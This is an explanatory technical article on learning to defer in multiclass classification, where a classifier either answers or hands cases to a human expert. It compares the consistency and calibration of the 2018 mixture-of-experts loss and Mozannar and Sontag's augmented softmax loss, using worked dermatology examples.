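# Learning to defer: are the deferral rules calibrated and consistent in multiclass classification?

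## What are a deferral rule, a consistent loss and a calibrated probability?

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that trains a classifier either to answer each input itself or to hand it to an expert, usually a person. The training data include the expert's past answers, so the classifier can learn where that expert is strong or weak. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, trace the modern formulation to a 2018 paper by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel and to Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). Proposed uses include reading medical images and moderating content, where software filters the obvious violations and human moderators screen the rest. Researchers judge such a system on two theoretical properties. Consistency is whether training leads to the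 best possible split of cases between classifier and expert, and calibration is whether the probabilities the system outputs match what happens.

A clinic might use software that either assigns a photograph of a skin lesion to one of K diagnoses or sends the patient to a dermatologist. In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) tested their system on skin lesion diagnosis, hate speech detection and galaxy classification.

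Each training example is a triple (x, y, m), where x is the photograph, y is the true diagnosis and m is the dermatologist's answer. Both y and m may come from people. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) gives a chest X-ray example in which y is the consensus of three or more radiologists and m is the reading of one radiologist who took no part in that consensus. The dermatologist may use information that x leaves out, such as the patient's history or the feel of the lesion. This information enters the training data only through m.

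Write f(x) for the system's decision, which is either one of the K classes or the symbol ⊥, meaning "defer". The deferral loss on one example is then

ℓ(f(x), y, m) = 1 if f(x) is a class other than y, or if f(x) = ⊥ and m ≠ y; otherwise 0.

A wrong answer incurs a loss of 1, whether it comes from the classifier or the dermatologist. The deferral rule is the part of f that determines which of them answers, and coverage is the share of cases the classifier answers. At 80 per cent coverage, the dermatologist sees one patient in five.

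### The best deferral rule

The class probability η_k(x) is the true probability that input x belongs to class k, and the expert accuracy a(x) is the true probability that the expert answers x correctly. The best rule is to defer when a(x) is larger than the largest η_k(x), and otherwise to choose the most probable class.

The proof is short. At a fixed x, answering with class k has expected loss 1 − η_k(x), and deferring has expected loss 1 − a(x). The total expected loss is the average of these over x, so picking the smallest at every x gives the smallest total. (When the two sides tie, Mozannar and Sontag defer and Montreuil and colleagues let the classifier answer; the expected loss is the same.)

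Suppose there are three diagnoses (benign mole, melanoma and benign keratosis), and that for one photograph η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a = 0.6. Over 100 such patients, the classifier does best by always answering "mole", which produces 50 errors on average. The dermatologist makes 40 on average, so it is better to defer.

The dermatologist's accuracy of 0.6 exceeds the largest class probability, 0.5, so the dermatologist must have information that the photograph lacks. If the answer depended only on the photograph and chance, with probability q_k of answering k, then a(x) would equal the sum of η_k(x)·q_k over the classes. This sum is a weighted average of the class probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Verma and Nalisnick explicitly assume that extra knowledge is what allows the expert to outperform the best possible classifier. A real classifier, trained on finite data, falls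 short of the best possible one, so deferral can help even when the expert sees nothing extra.

Some versions of the loss add a fee for the expert's time. Mozannar and Sontag allow this fee to vary with x, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) attaches a known fee to each of several experts. With a fee β, the expected loss from deferring is 1 − a(x) + β, so the rule is to defer when a(x) − β exceeds the largest η_k(x). For the photograph above, any fee over 0.1 changes the decision from deferring to predicting.

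A simpler version of this rule is half a century older than learning to defer. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the optimum rule for rejecting uncertain inputs when there is no expert and the classifier may decline to answer for a fixed loss c. In the multiclass form given in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020), the classifier should decline whenever the largest η_k(x) is at most 1 − c. This is the deferral rule with a(x) = 1 − c for every x. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) describes the fixed loss as taking the place of an expert's known accuracy.

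In learning to defer, a(x) varies and nobody knows it in advance. Chow's rule always treats two photographs with the same largest class probability alike, but the best deferral rule may send one to the dermatologist and leave the other with the software, because the dermatologist is good at one kind of lesion and poor at the other.

### Surrogate losses and consistency

In practice a model, often a neural network, computes K + 1 scores for each input: class scores g_1(x) to g_K(x) and a deferral score g_⊥(x). The system defers if g_⊥(x) is the largest and otherwise answers with the top-scoring class. Training should make the average deferral loss as low as possible, but gradient methods cannot minimize this loss directly. Suppose the class scores are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1 and the deferral score is 0.9. Raising the deferral score to 0.95 changes neither the decision nor the loss. Just past 1.0,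 the system defers instead and the loss may jump by a full unit. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined, so it gives gradient methods no direction in which to adjust the scores.

Better search algorithms do not make the direct approach tractable in general. Mozannar and colleagues study one of the simplest settings, in which there are two classes, the classifier and the deferral rule each divide the inputs with one flat boundary, and some such pair is guaranteed to make no errors. They prove that even here no polynomial-time algorithm can find a pair reliably better than coin-flipping, unless the complexity classes NP and RP coincide, which few theorists believe. Their proof uses an expert who always answers 0. The team then answers 1 only where the classifier picks 1 and the rule does not defer. This region is the overlap of two half-spaces, and learning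 such an overlap had already been proved hard. Without the expert the task is easy, since linear programming finds a perfect linear classifier whenever one exists. The same paper gives an exact method, a mixed-integer program with two binary variables per training example, but it is practical only for moderately sized problems.

So researchers train on a surrogate loss, a smoother function of the scores that gradient methods can minimise, and hope that low surrogate loss brings low deferral loss. Whether it does depends on the surrogate. As a toy example, write 1[·] for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 when it does not, and take

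(g_⊥(x) − 1[m = y])² + Σ_k (g_k(x) − 1[y = k])².

An average squared distance is smallest at the mean, so with enough data this loss reaches its minimum at g_⊥(x) = a(x) and g_k(x) = η_k(x), and comparing the scores reproduces the best rule. If the squares are replaced with absolute values, the minimum moves to the median, which for a yes-or-no quantity is 1 whenever the probability exceeds one half. At an input where the best class has probability 0.7 and the expert accuracy is 0.6, both scores become 1. The classifier should answer here, but a system that defers on ties will wrongly defer, however much data it has.

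The squared version is consistent and the absolute version is not. Cao and colleagues call a surrogate consistent if any scores that minimise its expected value also give a decision with the lowest possible expected deferral loss. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* uses a slightly more careful definition, which requires the deferral loss to approach its lowest value whenever a sequence of models brings the surrogate loss towards its own. This is necessary because some surrogates never reach their minimum. For instance, when an input's class is certain, minimising the exponential loss used in boosting pushes the score towards infinity.

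Consistency is a guarantee under ideal conditions. In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, the standard treatment for ordinary two-class problems, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) separate three sources of error: a finite sample, a limited set of functions, and the use of a surrogate in place of the real loss. They isolate the error due to the surrogate by working with exact expectations and allowing every measurable function. Consistency for deferral relies on the same idealisation, so it assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any function, and an optimiser that reaches the minimum. Mozannar and Sontag themselves caution that it may not guarantee much when the model class is too small to contain the best rule. It also doesn't describe how training proceeds, which Montreuil and colleagues argue matters more as the number of experts grows.

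### Calibration

Calibration is a property of probabilities. Let â(x) be the system's estimate of the expert accuracy. It is calibrated if, for every value c that it takes,

P(M = Y | â(X) = c) = c,

where X, Y and M are the random versions of x, y and m. Among the lesions for which the system outputs 0.7, the dermatologist is right on 70 per cent. A single case cannot test this, because the dermatologist is simply right or wrong on it. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, which catalogues 82 such measures, illustrates the idea with ten cases at 0.7 of which seven turn out right.

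Since a system rarely outputs exactly the same number twice, the usual measure sorts predictions into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |observed frequency in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|,

with n_b of the N predictions in bin b. Suppose the system gives the dermatologist 0.9 on 60 lesions, of which the dermatologist gets 48 right, and 0.6 on another 40, of which the dermatologist gets 24 right. The first bin is off by 0.1 and the second by nothing, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, or 6 per cent.

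The ECE depends on the choice of bins, sometimes strongly, as Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025) stress in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*. Suppose half the estimates are 0.9 where the true probability is 0.8, and the other half are 0.6 where it is 0.7. The ECE is 10 per cent if each half has its own bin, but zero if one bin holds all the estimates, because the errors cancel.

For class probabilities, Lane distinguishes calibration of the top class only, of each class separately, and of the whole vector of K probabilities at once, which is the strictest. Verma and Nalisnick note that these standards are equivalent for a yes-or-no event such as "the expert is right".

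The word "calibrated" also has a second, more recent use in this literature, which causes confusion. Bartlett and colleagues call a two-class surrogate "classification-calibrated" if minimising it at each input always yields a score whose sign gives the correct decision. *Unifying Lower Bounds on Prediction Dimension of Consistent Convex Surrogates* (2021) uses "calibrated" alone in a similar sense: a suboptimal decision can never reach the lowest surrogate loss. This is a condition on losses, closely related to consistency, and does not concern whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, Charoenphakdee and colleagues list the hinge loss, used in support vector machines, as classification-calibrated but unable to recover class probabilities. Cao and colleagues use both senses in one paper. It is safer to call losses consistent and keep "calibrated" for probabilities.

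### Each property without the other

Suppose the clinic sees two kinds of lesion equally often. The dermatologist is right on 90 per cent of the first kind and 30 per cent of the second, and the largest class probability is 0.5 for both. A model that outputs 0.6, the dermatologist's average accuracy, for every photograph is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But 0.6 always exceeds 0.5, so the system defers every case and errs 40 per cent of the time. The best rule defers only the first kind and errs 30 per cent of the time. Because a constant estimate contains no information about which cases suit the expert, using it is equivalent to using Chow's rule with c = 0.4. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic similarly point out that an ordinary classifier that outputs the overall class frequencies for every input is calibrated but no more accurate than chance.

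Calibration averages over all inputs that receive the same predicted probability, but the deferral rule requires a comparison at each input. The constant model is an extreme case because it gives every input the same probability. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that even a classifier calibrated on its whole probability vector can be far from the true probabilities at individual inputs.

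A system can also make good decisions with bad probabilities. If it outputs (0.51, 0.29, 0.20) for the classes and 0.99 for the dermatologist on the photograph with η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a = 0.6, it overstates the expert's accuracy by 39 percentage points but still correctly defers. The decision depends only on which class scores highest and whether the deferral score is above it. Charoenphakdee and colleagues build their method for Chow's problem on this observation. With a rejection cost of 0.2, it is enough to know whether a class probability exceeds 0.8, not by how much.

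Calibration matters for deferral because people read the probabilities and because circumstances change. Cao and colleagues want reliable estimates so that staff can triage cases. The stronger reason is that a change in fees can make an uncalibrated system defer wrongly. If the clinic introduces a charge of 0.15 per consultation after training, the true values give 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45, which is below 0.5, so the software should now answer. The distorted values give 0.99 − 0.15 = 0.84, which is still far above 0.51, so the system keeps sending the patient to the dermatologist.

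## What did Madras and colleagues propose in 2018, and is it consistent or calibrated?

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel posted *Predict Responsibly* in November 2017 and presented it at NeurIPS in December 2018, so later papers date it to 2018. It began as work on fairness. Many organisations use an automated model as a first stage and a person as a second, and a model trained in isolation may hand over cases on which that person is biased or careless. The paper proposed training the first stage on the person's decisions as well as the true labels. The resulting loss is not consistent for the deferral loss, and its gate does not estimate the person's accuracy, though Madras and colleagues had not set out to achieve either property.

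### The model

The labels are binary, so in the clinic y = 1 could mean melanoma and y = 0 anything else. The classifier sees the photograph x and outputs a probability of melanoma. The expert, whom the paper calls the decision-maker, sees x and side information z and also gives a probability. A gate s equals 1 if the system passes the case to the expert, which the paper calls PASS, and 0 if the classifier answers.

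Write p_M for the probability that the classifier gives to the true label and p_D for the probability that the expert gives to it. The likelihood of the whole system over the training cases is

∏_i p_M,i^(1 − s_i) · p_D,i^(s_i),

so each case contributes the probability given by whoever answers it. The negative logarithm turns this product into a sum,

Σ_i [(1 − s_i) · ℓ_M,i + s_i · ℓ_D,i],

where ℓ_M = −log p_M and ℓ_D = −log p_D are the log-losses of the classifier and the expert. Giving the true label a probability of 0.9 costs 0.105, and giving it 0.1 costs 2.303. The sum has the same shape as the deferral loss, with log-losses where the deferral loss has ones and zeros.

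Madras and colleagues propose two ways to train such a system. In the first, they train an ordinary classifier and then set two thresholds. The system answers "benign" when the probability of melanoma is below the lower threshold, "melanoma" when it is above the upper one, and passes everything in between to the expert. The expert's decisions influence the thresholds, but the system always treats two photographs with the same predicted probability the same way, as under Chow's rule.

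The second method can separate those two photographs, because it learns the gate as a function of the input. A gate that is either 0 or 1 gives gradient methods nothing to work with, so the method replaces it with a probability π(x) of passing. The expected loss on one case becomes

(1 − π) · ℓ_M + π · ℓ_D.

This is a mixture-of-experts loss, named after an older family of models in which a gate divides the inputs among several predictors. Here one predictor is a person, whom training cannot change. According to Mozannar and Sontag, the paper estimates the gradient through a smooth approximation to the random choice of s, while the released code uses π. They also point out that the method blocks the gate's gradient from reaching the classifier. The classifier therefore learns from the labels alone and does not specialise in the cases the expert finds hard.

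In the 2018 model, the expert is a fixed black box. Training uses the expert's outputs on past cases, without a formula for where the expert errs or access to z. One of the NeurIPS reviewers of *Predict Responsibly* (2018) described the expert's behaviour as "specific (but unknown)". Some accounts of this work mistakenly describe the expert's error profile as known, perhaps because the researchers built the experts used in the experiments and so knew their weaknesses.

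The method needs more than a list of the expert's answers, because computing ℓ_D requires a probability. Most later work records only the answer m. The same reviewer worried that the clinic must have both true labels and expert decisions for the same cases, and must collect them again for each new expert. Madras and colleagues replied that a system could learn trends common to many experts, or use crowdsourced decisions, and the reviewer raised the paper's score.

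### Rejection learning as a special case

The paper's theorem connects this model to rejection learning, Chow's setting with a fixed penalty for declining to answer. With a penalty γ_reject, the rejection loss on one case is (1 − s) · ℓ_M + s · γ_reject. Adding a penalty γ_defer to the deferral objective gives (1 − s) · ℓ_M + s · (ℓ_D + γ_defer). If the expert's loss is α on every case, setting γ_defer = γ_reject − α makes the two expressions identical. For instance, with α = 0.3 and a rejection penalty of 0.5, the deferral penalty is 0.2.

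As the reviewer noticed, the original objective doesn't include the added penalty, and without it the two problems coincide only if the penalty for rejecting equals α. The main point still holds, that rejection learning is learning to defer to an expert who is equally good on every input.

### Experiments with three kinds of expert

The 2018 experiments used two datasets that fairness researchers had already studied. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict reoffending. The Health data contain patient records, and the task is to predict the Charlson Index, a measure of how many serious illnesses a patient has. The researchers trained classifiers to stand in for human experts and gave them features that the deferring model did not receive.

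Madras and colleagues tried three kinds of expert. One was accurate but did not account for fairness. Another was strongly biased, because its training rewarded unequal treatment of groups. The third was inconsistent, making good decisions overall but unreliable ones for one subgroup. To control bias in the combined system, they added a penalty, with an adjustable weight, for differences in error rates between groups.

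The deferring models gave better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than models trained by rejection learning, and they still improved the system when the expert was biased or inconsistent. With the inconsistent expert, the deferring model learned to pass on fewer cases from the subgroup on which that expert was unreliable. A rejecting model cannot learn this, because it is trained without the expert's decisions. The reviewer called the comparison "not quite fair" because the deferring model had this extra data and the experiments did not measure what it would cost to collect.

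In 2023 Mozannar and colleagues compared seven methods on about 1,000 COMPAS recidivism cases, using separate predictions by real people, and found much smaller differences. The mixture-of-experts loss reached 66.3 per cent accuracy, and all seven methods fell between 66.2 and 68.2 per cent. They measured only accuracy, so the comparison does not test the fairness results.

### What the gate probability means

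At a fixed x, let L_M and L_D be the average log-losses of the classifier and the expert. The expected objective is (1 − π) · L_M + π · L_D, which is a straight line in π with slope L_D − L_M, so it has a minimum at 0 or 1. The best π is 1 if the expert has the lower log-loss and 0 if the classifier does, and every value is equally good if they tie. Minimizing the objective therefore doesn't make π(x) the probability that the expert is right.

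Suppose the expert has a lower log-loss than the classifier on two groups of lesions and is right on 80 per cent of one group and 99 per cent of the other. The best gate outputs 1 for both. As an estimate of the expert's accuracy, that is 20 percentage points too high for the first group and 1 point too high for the second. A partly trained gate will output values between 0 and 1, but training pushes them towards 0 or 1, not towards the expert's accuracy a(x). The system can still have calibrated class probabilities, because the classifier's average log-loss is smallest when its predicted probabilities equal the true ones, but it provides no estimate of the expert's accuracy.

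### Log-loss and errors

The gate's decision could be right even if π has no useful meaning as a probability. But the gate compares log-losses, while the best deferral rule compares error rates, and the two comparisons can disagree.

In a hypothetical group of photographs that look alike to the software, the dermatologist has side information that settles the answer for 60 per cent of patients, and gives the correct answer with certainty. For the other 40 per cent, the dermatologist gives each answer a probability of one half. The dermatologist's average log-loss is 0.4 × log 2 = 0.277, and the error rate is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The classifier is right with probability 0.85 and reports that probability, so its log-loss is −0.85 log 0.85 − 0.15 log 0.15 = 0.423 and its error rate is 0.15.

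The dermatologist has the lower log-loss, so the optimal gate defers all these cases. The team then makes 20 errors per 100 patients, whereas the classifier alone would have made 15. More data would not help, because the calculation already uses exact averages. Bad probabilities are not the cause either, since both parties are perfectly calibrated. The two measures disagree because log-loss heavily rewards the dermatologist's certainty on the easy 60 per cent of cases, while the error count depends only on whether each answer is correct.

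The disagreement can also go the other way. Suppose a dermatologist always claims 99 per cent confidence and is right 95 per cent of the time, which gives an average log-loss of 0.240. A classifier that claims 94 per cent confidence and is right 94 per cent of the time has a log-loss of 0.227, so the gate keeps the case with the classifier even though the dermatologist errs less often. An expert who claims complete certainty and is wrong even once has an infinite average loss.

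Madras and colleagues wanted a system with high likelihood and fair outcomes, and a gate that picks the lower log-loss at each input does maximise the likelihood, so none of this is a mistake by their standard. This aim is sensible if someone downstream will use the probabilities, say to decide how urgently to treat a patient. The objective is inconsistent only for the deferral loss, which counts errors and became the usual target later.

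### The multiclass extension

In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag proposed a loss of their own for K classes, and then extended the 2018 approach to K classes to show that it is inconsistent. Let p_k(x) be the softmax probabilities that come from the class scores g_1(x) to g_K(x), and let a separate pair of scores determine π(x). Their version of the loss is

−(1 − π(x)) · log p_y(x) + π(x) · 1[m ≠ y].

This version needs only the expert's answer, so it is easier to apply than the original. But unlike the original, it measures the classifier's performance by log-loss and the expert's by errors.

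Their proof of inconsistency minimises the expected loss in two steps. At a fixed x, the expected loss is

(1 − π) · (−Σ_k η_k log p_k) + π · (1 − a).

For any π below 1, the best choice of p is the vector of true class probabilities η. The first bracket then equals the entropy H(η) = −Σ_k η_k log η_k, which measures how uncertain the class is. The expected loss is again linear in π, so minimizing it makes the gate defer when H(η) is at least 1 − a. The best rule instead defers when the classifier's error rate, 1 − max_k η_k, is at least 1 − a.

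If the dermatologist's accuracy on the earlier photograph, with η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), is instead a = 0.4, the classifier should answer, because its error rate is 0.5 and the dermatologist's is 0.6. The entropy of η is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03, which is larger than 0.6, so the gate defers. It would defer even to a dermatologist who was always wrong, because 1.03 is also larger than that dermatologist's error rate of 1.

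The exact minimizer of this loss can only err by deferring too much. The entropy is the average of the terms −log η_k, each of which is at least −log(max_k η_k). Since −log t ≥ 1 − t, the entropy is at least 1 − max_k η_k, which is the classifier's error rate. The gate therefore always overstates the benefit of deferring to the expert.

According to Mozannar and Sontag, more information about the expert would not make the loss consistent, because the problem is in the classifier's part of the loss. Setting that part to 1 for an error and 0 otherwise would make the loss consistent, but gradient methods could no longer train the class scores. The extension does have a weaker guarantee, realizable consistency, which applies when the model class contains a rule that makes no errors.

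### Why it never deferred on CIFAR-10

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) then tested the approach on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. Their simulated expert was always right on the first k classes and guessed uniformly among all ten on the rest. The classifier was a large convolutional network with about 90 per cent accuracy. The mixture-of-experts system almost never deferred for any k below 8, and its accuracy was 90.40 per cent for every k from 1 to 7. At k = 7, a system trained with their own loss reached 96.49 per cent, and a baseline that trains separate models to predict the class and whether the expert is correct reached 95.5 per cent.

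For k = 8 and k = 9, the system did defer partway through training, and its best versions, from around epoch 100 of 200, reached 94.48 and 95.09 per cent respectively. By the end of training, it had stopped deferring for these values of k too.

According to the proof, the ideal system defers too often, but this one did not defer at all. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this to overfitting. For this test they went back to log-losses for both the network and the expert. Since the expert supplied only answers, they set its loss to almost 0 for a correct answer and log 10, or 2.303, for a wrong one. The network eventually memorised the training images, so its training loss fell to nearly zero on all of them. The expert's loss was also nearly zero on the first k classes, so deferring gained nothing there, and on the other classes it increased the loss. A gate trained only on these losses will therefore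 learn never to defer. On new images the network was wrong about one time in ten, and the expert would have corrected the errors on the first k classes, but the training losses did not reflect this.

Mozannar and Sontag list the result under the heading of consistency and take it as a hint that consistency is crucial in practice, but they explain it by overfitting. Consistency concerns unlimited data, where a network that really did classify every image correctly would have no reason to defer. They suggest training the classifier and the gate on different data, which would address the overfitting but not the inconsistency. They also report that the 2018 paper's description of one parameter did not match the code, so their result is for their own implementation.

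In 2023 Mozannar and colleagues found the opposite failure, using a similar expert and a much smaller three-layer network. At k = 5 the mixture-of-experts loss scored 55.0 per cent, while the other losses designed for deferral scored between 78.5 and 79.5 per cent. An expert who is perfect on five classes and right one time in ten on the other five has an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55 per cent, so the system probably deferred nearly everything. A likely reason is that an untrained ten-class model has a log-loss of about 2.3, while the expert's penalty in the multiclass loss is never more than 1. The gate therefore moves towards deferring early in training, and as π approaches 1 the factor 1 − π shrinks the classifier's training signal towards zero.

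The approach still did well on some tasks in the same benchmark. It had the highest accuracy of the seven methods, 99.2 per cent, on synthetic data for which an error-free linear system existed, and tied for the highest, at 97.8 per cent, on detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. But on the noisiest version of an ImageNet task it scored 60.4 per cent, while the best method scored 75.6.

### Later mixtures

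The 2018 loss averages two logarithms. A natural alternative takes the logarithm of the average, which is the actual log-likelihood of a system that chooses its answerer at random. With one expert, a gate weight w for that expert and classifier probabilities c_k, the loss is

−log(w · 1[m = y] + (1 − w) · c_y).

Hemmer and colleagues used a loss of this kind for several experts in 2022, and *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) states that their loss is also inconsistent.

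For example, suppose there are two classes with η = (0.7, 0.3), and the expert is right with probability 0.75 whichever class is true. The expected loss is smallest at w = 0.4375 and c = (0.78, 0.22). The system defers only if w is above one half, so the classifier answers and errs 30 per cent of the time, while the expert would err 25 per cent. The gate value w now settles between 0 and 1, but it still does not estimate the expert's accuracy, which is 0.75.

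Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) build on this approach in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*. They treat the choice of answerer as a hidden variable and alternate between inferring which answerer probably produced each training label and updating the gate and the models to match. This lets them train when each expert has labelled only some of the cases. They also allow training the classifier separately on the true labels. In the example above, that fixes c at (0.7, 0.3), and the best gate weight is still about 0.44.

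Nguyen and colleagues also control how many cases each party receives, by imposing workload limits as a constraint on the step that assigns credit. The more obvious method, penalising the gate for missing a coverage target, was too sensitive to the penalty weight. On CIFAR-100, with a target coverage of 20 per cent, a weight of 1 produced a classifier that handled no cases and a weight of 50 produced one that handled them all. Searching between these values did not converge.

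## How does the first consistent multiclass loss work?

The augmented softmax loss, which Mozannar and Sontag published in 2020, treats deferral as one more class. A single softmax covers the K diagnoses and the option of sending the patient to the dermatologist. Earlier researchers had tried to train the classifier and the rejection rule as two separate functions. This approach works for two classes, but its natural extensions to three or more are inconsistent.

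### Why two functions failed with three classes

The earlier work concerned Chow's problem, in which declining to answer has a fixed cost c. Alongside the class scores, the system learns a second function r(x) and declines whenever r(x) is zero or less. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri had found a consistent loss of this kind for two classes in 2016. Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*, tried to extend it to K classes. One of their candidates, with a constant ρ to be chosen in advance, was

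Σ_{k≠y} exp(g_k(x) − g_y(x)) · exp(r(x)) + c · exp(−ρ · r(x)).

The first part penalises answering when a wrong class scores high, and the second penalises declining. At a fixed x, the best class scores reduce the expected value of the sum to S = (Σ_k √η_k)² − 1, so the expected loss is S·exp(r) + c·exp(−ρr). The system declines when r is negative, and the r that minimises this loss is negative exactly when S > ρc. The best rule instead declines when 1 − max_k η_k > c. With two classes, the largest probability determines the other, and therefore S, so a suitable ρ makes the two rules agree.

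With three classes, a single value of ρ no longer gives the correct rule for declining. If c = 0.2, the system should decline when the largest class probability is below 0.8. The probabilities (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) both lie on this boundary, but S is 0.80 for the first and 1.33 for the second, so the first requires ρ = 4 and the second ρ = 6.66. With ρ = 4, the system declines an input with probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), although answering would be wrong only 10 per cent of the time. With ρ = 6.66, it answers an input with probabilities (0.5, 0.49, 0.01) and is wrong half the time.

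Ni and colleagues proved a more general condition. For a convex, smooth loss of this type, the slope at r = 0 must be the same for every set of class probabilities whose largest member is 1 − c. Their candidates failed this condition with both exponential and logistic losses. In their 2019 tests on eight synthetic classes, with a rejection cost of 0.4, a version set to avoid wrongful rejections rejected nothing, while one set to avoid wrongful acceptances rejected 28.8 per cent of cases. An ordinary cross-entropy classifier with a threshold rejected 17.3 per cent and came closest to the best possible risk.

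Mozannar and Sontag describe this as a proof that consistency is impossible for such losses, but Ni and colleagues explicitly left the question open. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, later showed that consistency is possible. They chose a classifier loss whose lowest expected value depends only on the largest class probability. One such loss is one minus the softmax output for the true class, whose lowest expected value is 1 − max_k η_k. They acknowledge that this loss is hard to optimise, and they had more practical success training the classifier first, with ordinary cross-entropy, and then the rejection function. In their image tests with a fixed rejection cost, this two-stage version consistently beat the losses that treat rejection as an extra class.

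### Deferral as class K + 1

Mozannar and Sontag compare the deferral score with the highest class score instead of with zero. The decision rule itself then takes the maximum, so no separate function has to learn it.

They reach their loss through cost-sensitive learning, a type of classification in which each possible action has its own cost and the aim is to choose the one with the lowest expected cost. Let c_i be the cost of action i on one training example, where i is a class or ⊥, and let c_max be the highest of the K + 1 costs. Let s_i be the softmax output for action i,

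s_i(x) = exp(g_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(g_j(x)),

where the sum runs over all K classes and ⊥. The general loss is

−Σ_i (c_max − c_i) · log s_i(x).

The weight on each logarithm is the highest cost among the actions minus the cost of action i. The highest-cost action therefore gets zero weight, and training raises the outputs of low-cost actions.

For deferral without a fee, the costs are those of the deferral loss. At least one class is always wrong, so c_max = 1. The true class gets weight 1, every other class gets 0, and deferral gets 1 only if the expert is right. This leaves

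−log s_y(x) − 1[m = y] · log s_⊥(x).

If the dermatologist misdiagnosed a lesion, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, and training lowers the outputs for deferral and the wrong diagnoses. If the dermatologist got it right, training raises the outputs for both the true diagnosis and deferral. All the outputs must add up to 1, so each of these two limits how high the other can go.

The loss uses only whether the expert was right, not which wrong answer the expert gave. Using it requires adding one output unit to the network and changing the loss function. When an expert had labelled only part of the data, Mozannar and Sontag trained a model to predict the expert's errors and used its predictions for the examples the expert hadn't labelled.

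### The optimum

Montreuil and colleagues give the gradient of this loss for any number of experts. With one expert, the slope with respect to a class score g_k on a single example is

(1 + 1[m = y]) · s_k − 1[y = k].

At a fixed x, averaging over the possible labels and expert answers turns this into (1 + a)·s_k − η_k. For the deferral score, the average slope is (1 + a)·s_⊥ − a. Setting both to zero gives

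s_k(x) = η_k(x) / (1 + a(x)) and s_⊥(x) = a(x) / (1 + a(x)).

These add up to 1, as softmax outputs must, because the class probabilities add up to 1. The loss is convex in the scores, so this point is its minimum.

Every entry has the same denominator, so dividing by it doesn't change which entry is largest. The outputs therefore follow the best deferral rule, since the deferral output is the largest exactly when a(x) exceeds every η_k(x), and otherwise the most probable class has the largest output.

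For the photograph with η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a = 0.6, the denominator is 1.6 and the four outputs are

(0.3125, 0.1875, 0.125, 0.375).

The last output is the largest, so the system sends the patient to the dermatologist. If the dermatologist's accuracy is only 0.4, the outputs are (0.357, 0.214, 0.143, 0.286) and the software predicts "mole". The multiclass mixture-of-experts loss wrongly deferred in this case.

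The outputs are not class probabilities. The output for a mole is 0.3125, but the true probability is 0.5, and the class outputs shrink as the expert becomes more accurate. Recovering the expert's accuracy from the 0.375 output requires another formula, which can give impossible values when training is imperfect.

The general formula also handles a consultation fee, such as the earlier 0.15. If the dermatologist is wrong, deferring has the highest cost, 1.15, so the true diagnosis gets weight 1.15, each wrong diagnosis gets 0.15 and deferral gets 0. If the dermatologist is right, the true diagnosis gets 1, each wrong diagnosis gets 0 and deferral gets 0.85. For the same photograph, the average weights are 0.56, 0.36 and 0.26 for the three classes and 0.51 for deferral. Dividing by their sum gives outputs of (0.331, 0.213, 0.154, 0.302). The first class now has a larger output than deferral,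 so the software answers, as the best rule requires.

### Convexity, the upper bound and consistency

By Mozannar and Sontag's theorem, the loss is convex in the scores, is an upper bound on the deferral loss and is consistent. It is convex because each −log s_i is convex in the scores and has a nonnegative weight. This convexity does not extend to a neural network's internal weights, so training the network can still end in a poor local minimum.

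The upper bound follows from the decision rule. If the team gets a case wrong, either a wrong class or the deferral score came out at least as high as the score of the true class. The output for the true class is then at most one half, so −log s_y is at least log 2. In base-2 logarithms this equals 1, the size of the deferral loss. With natural logarithms it is only 0.693, so the bound holds for base 2 or for a suitably rescaled loss. (The choice of base doesn't affect where the minimum is.)

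This bound guarantees little in practice. Whenever the expert is right, s_y and s_⊥ add up to at most 1, so their product is at most one quarter and the loss on that case is at least 2 in base 2. If the dermatologist is right on at least half of all cases, the average surrogate loss is therefore at least 1. The deferral loss is never more than 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible value. The property that matters is consistency, which the derivation of the optimum establishes.

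### Other losses of the same form

The augmented softmax loss can be interpreted as ordinary cross-entropy on an imaginary problem with K + 1 classes. At a fixed x, the average weights are η_1 to η_K and a, which add up to 1 + a. Dividing each weight by this total gives the class probabilities of the imaginary problem, and the most probable class is always the best action.

Nothing in this argument depends on the logarithm. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, replace it with any multiclass loss φ(i, g), where i is the correct class and g the vector of K + 1 scores. For deferral without a fee, their construction is

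φ(y, g(x)) + 1[m = y] · φ(⊥, g(x)).

They prove that this sum is consistent for deferral if φ is consistent for ordinary classification. The sum is also convex if φ is convex. Using cross-entropy as φ gives Mozannar and Sontag's loss. With a squared loss, the best scores are the normalised weights, which are (0.3125, 0.1875, 0.125, 0.375) for the photograph.

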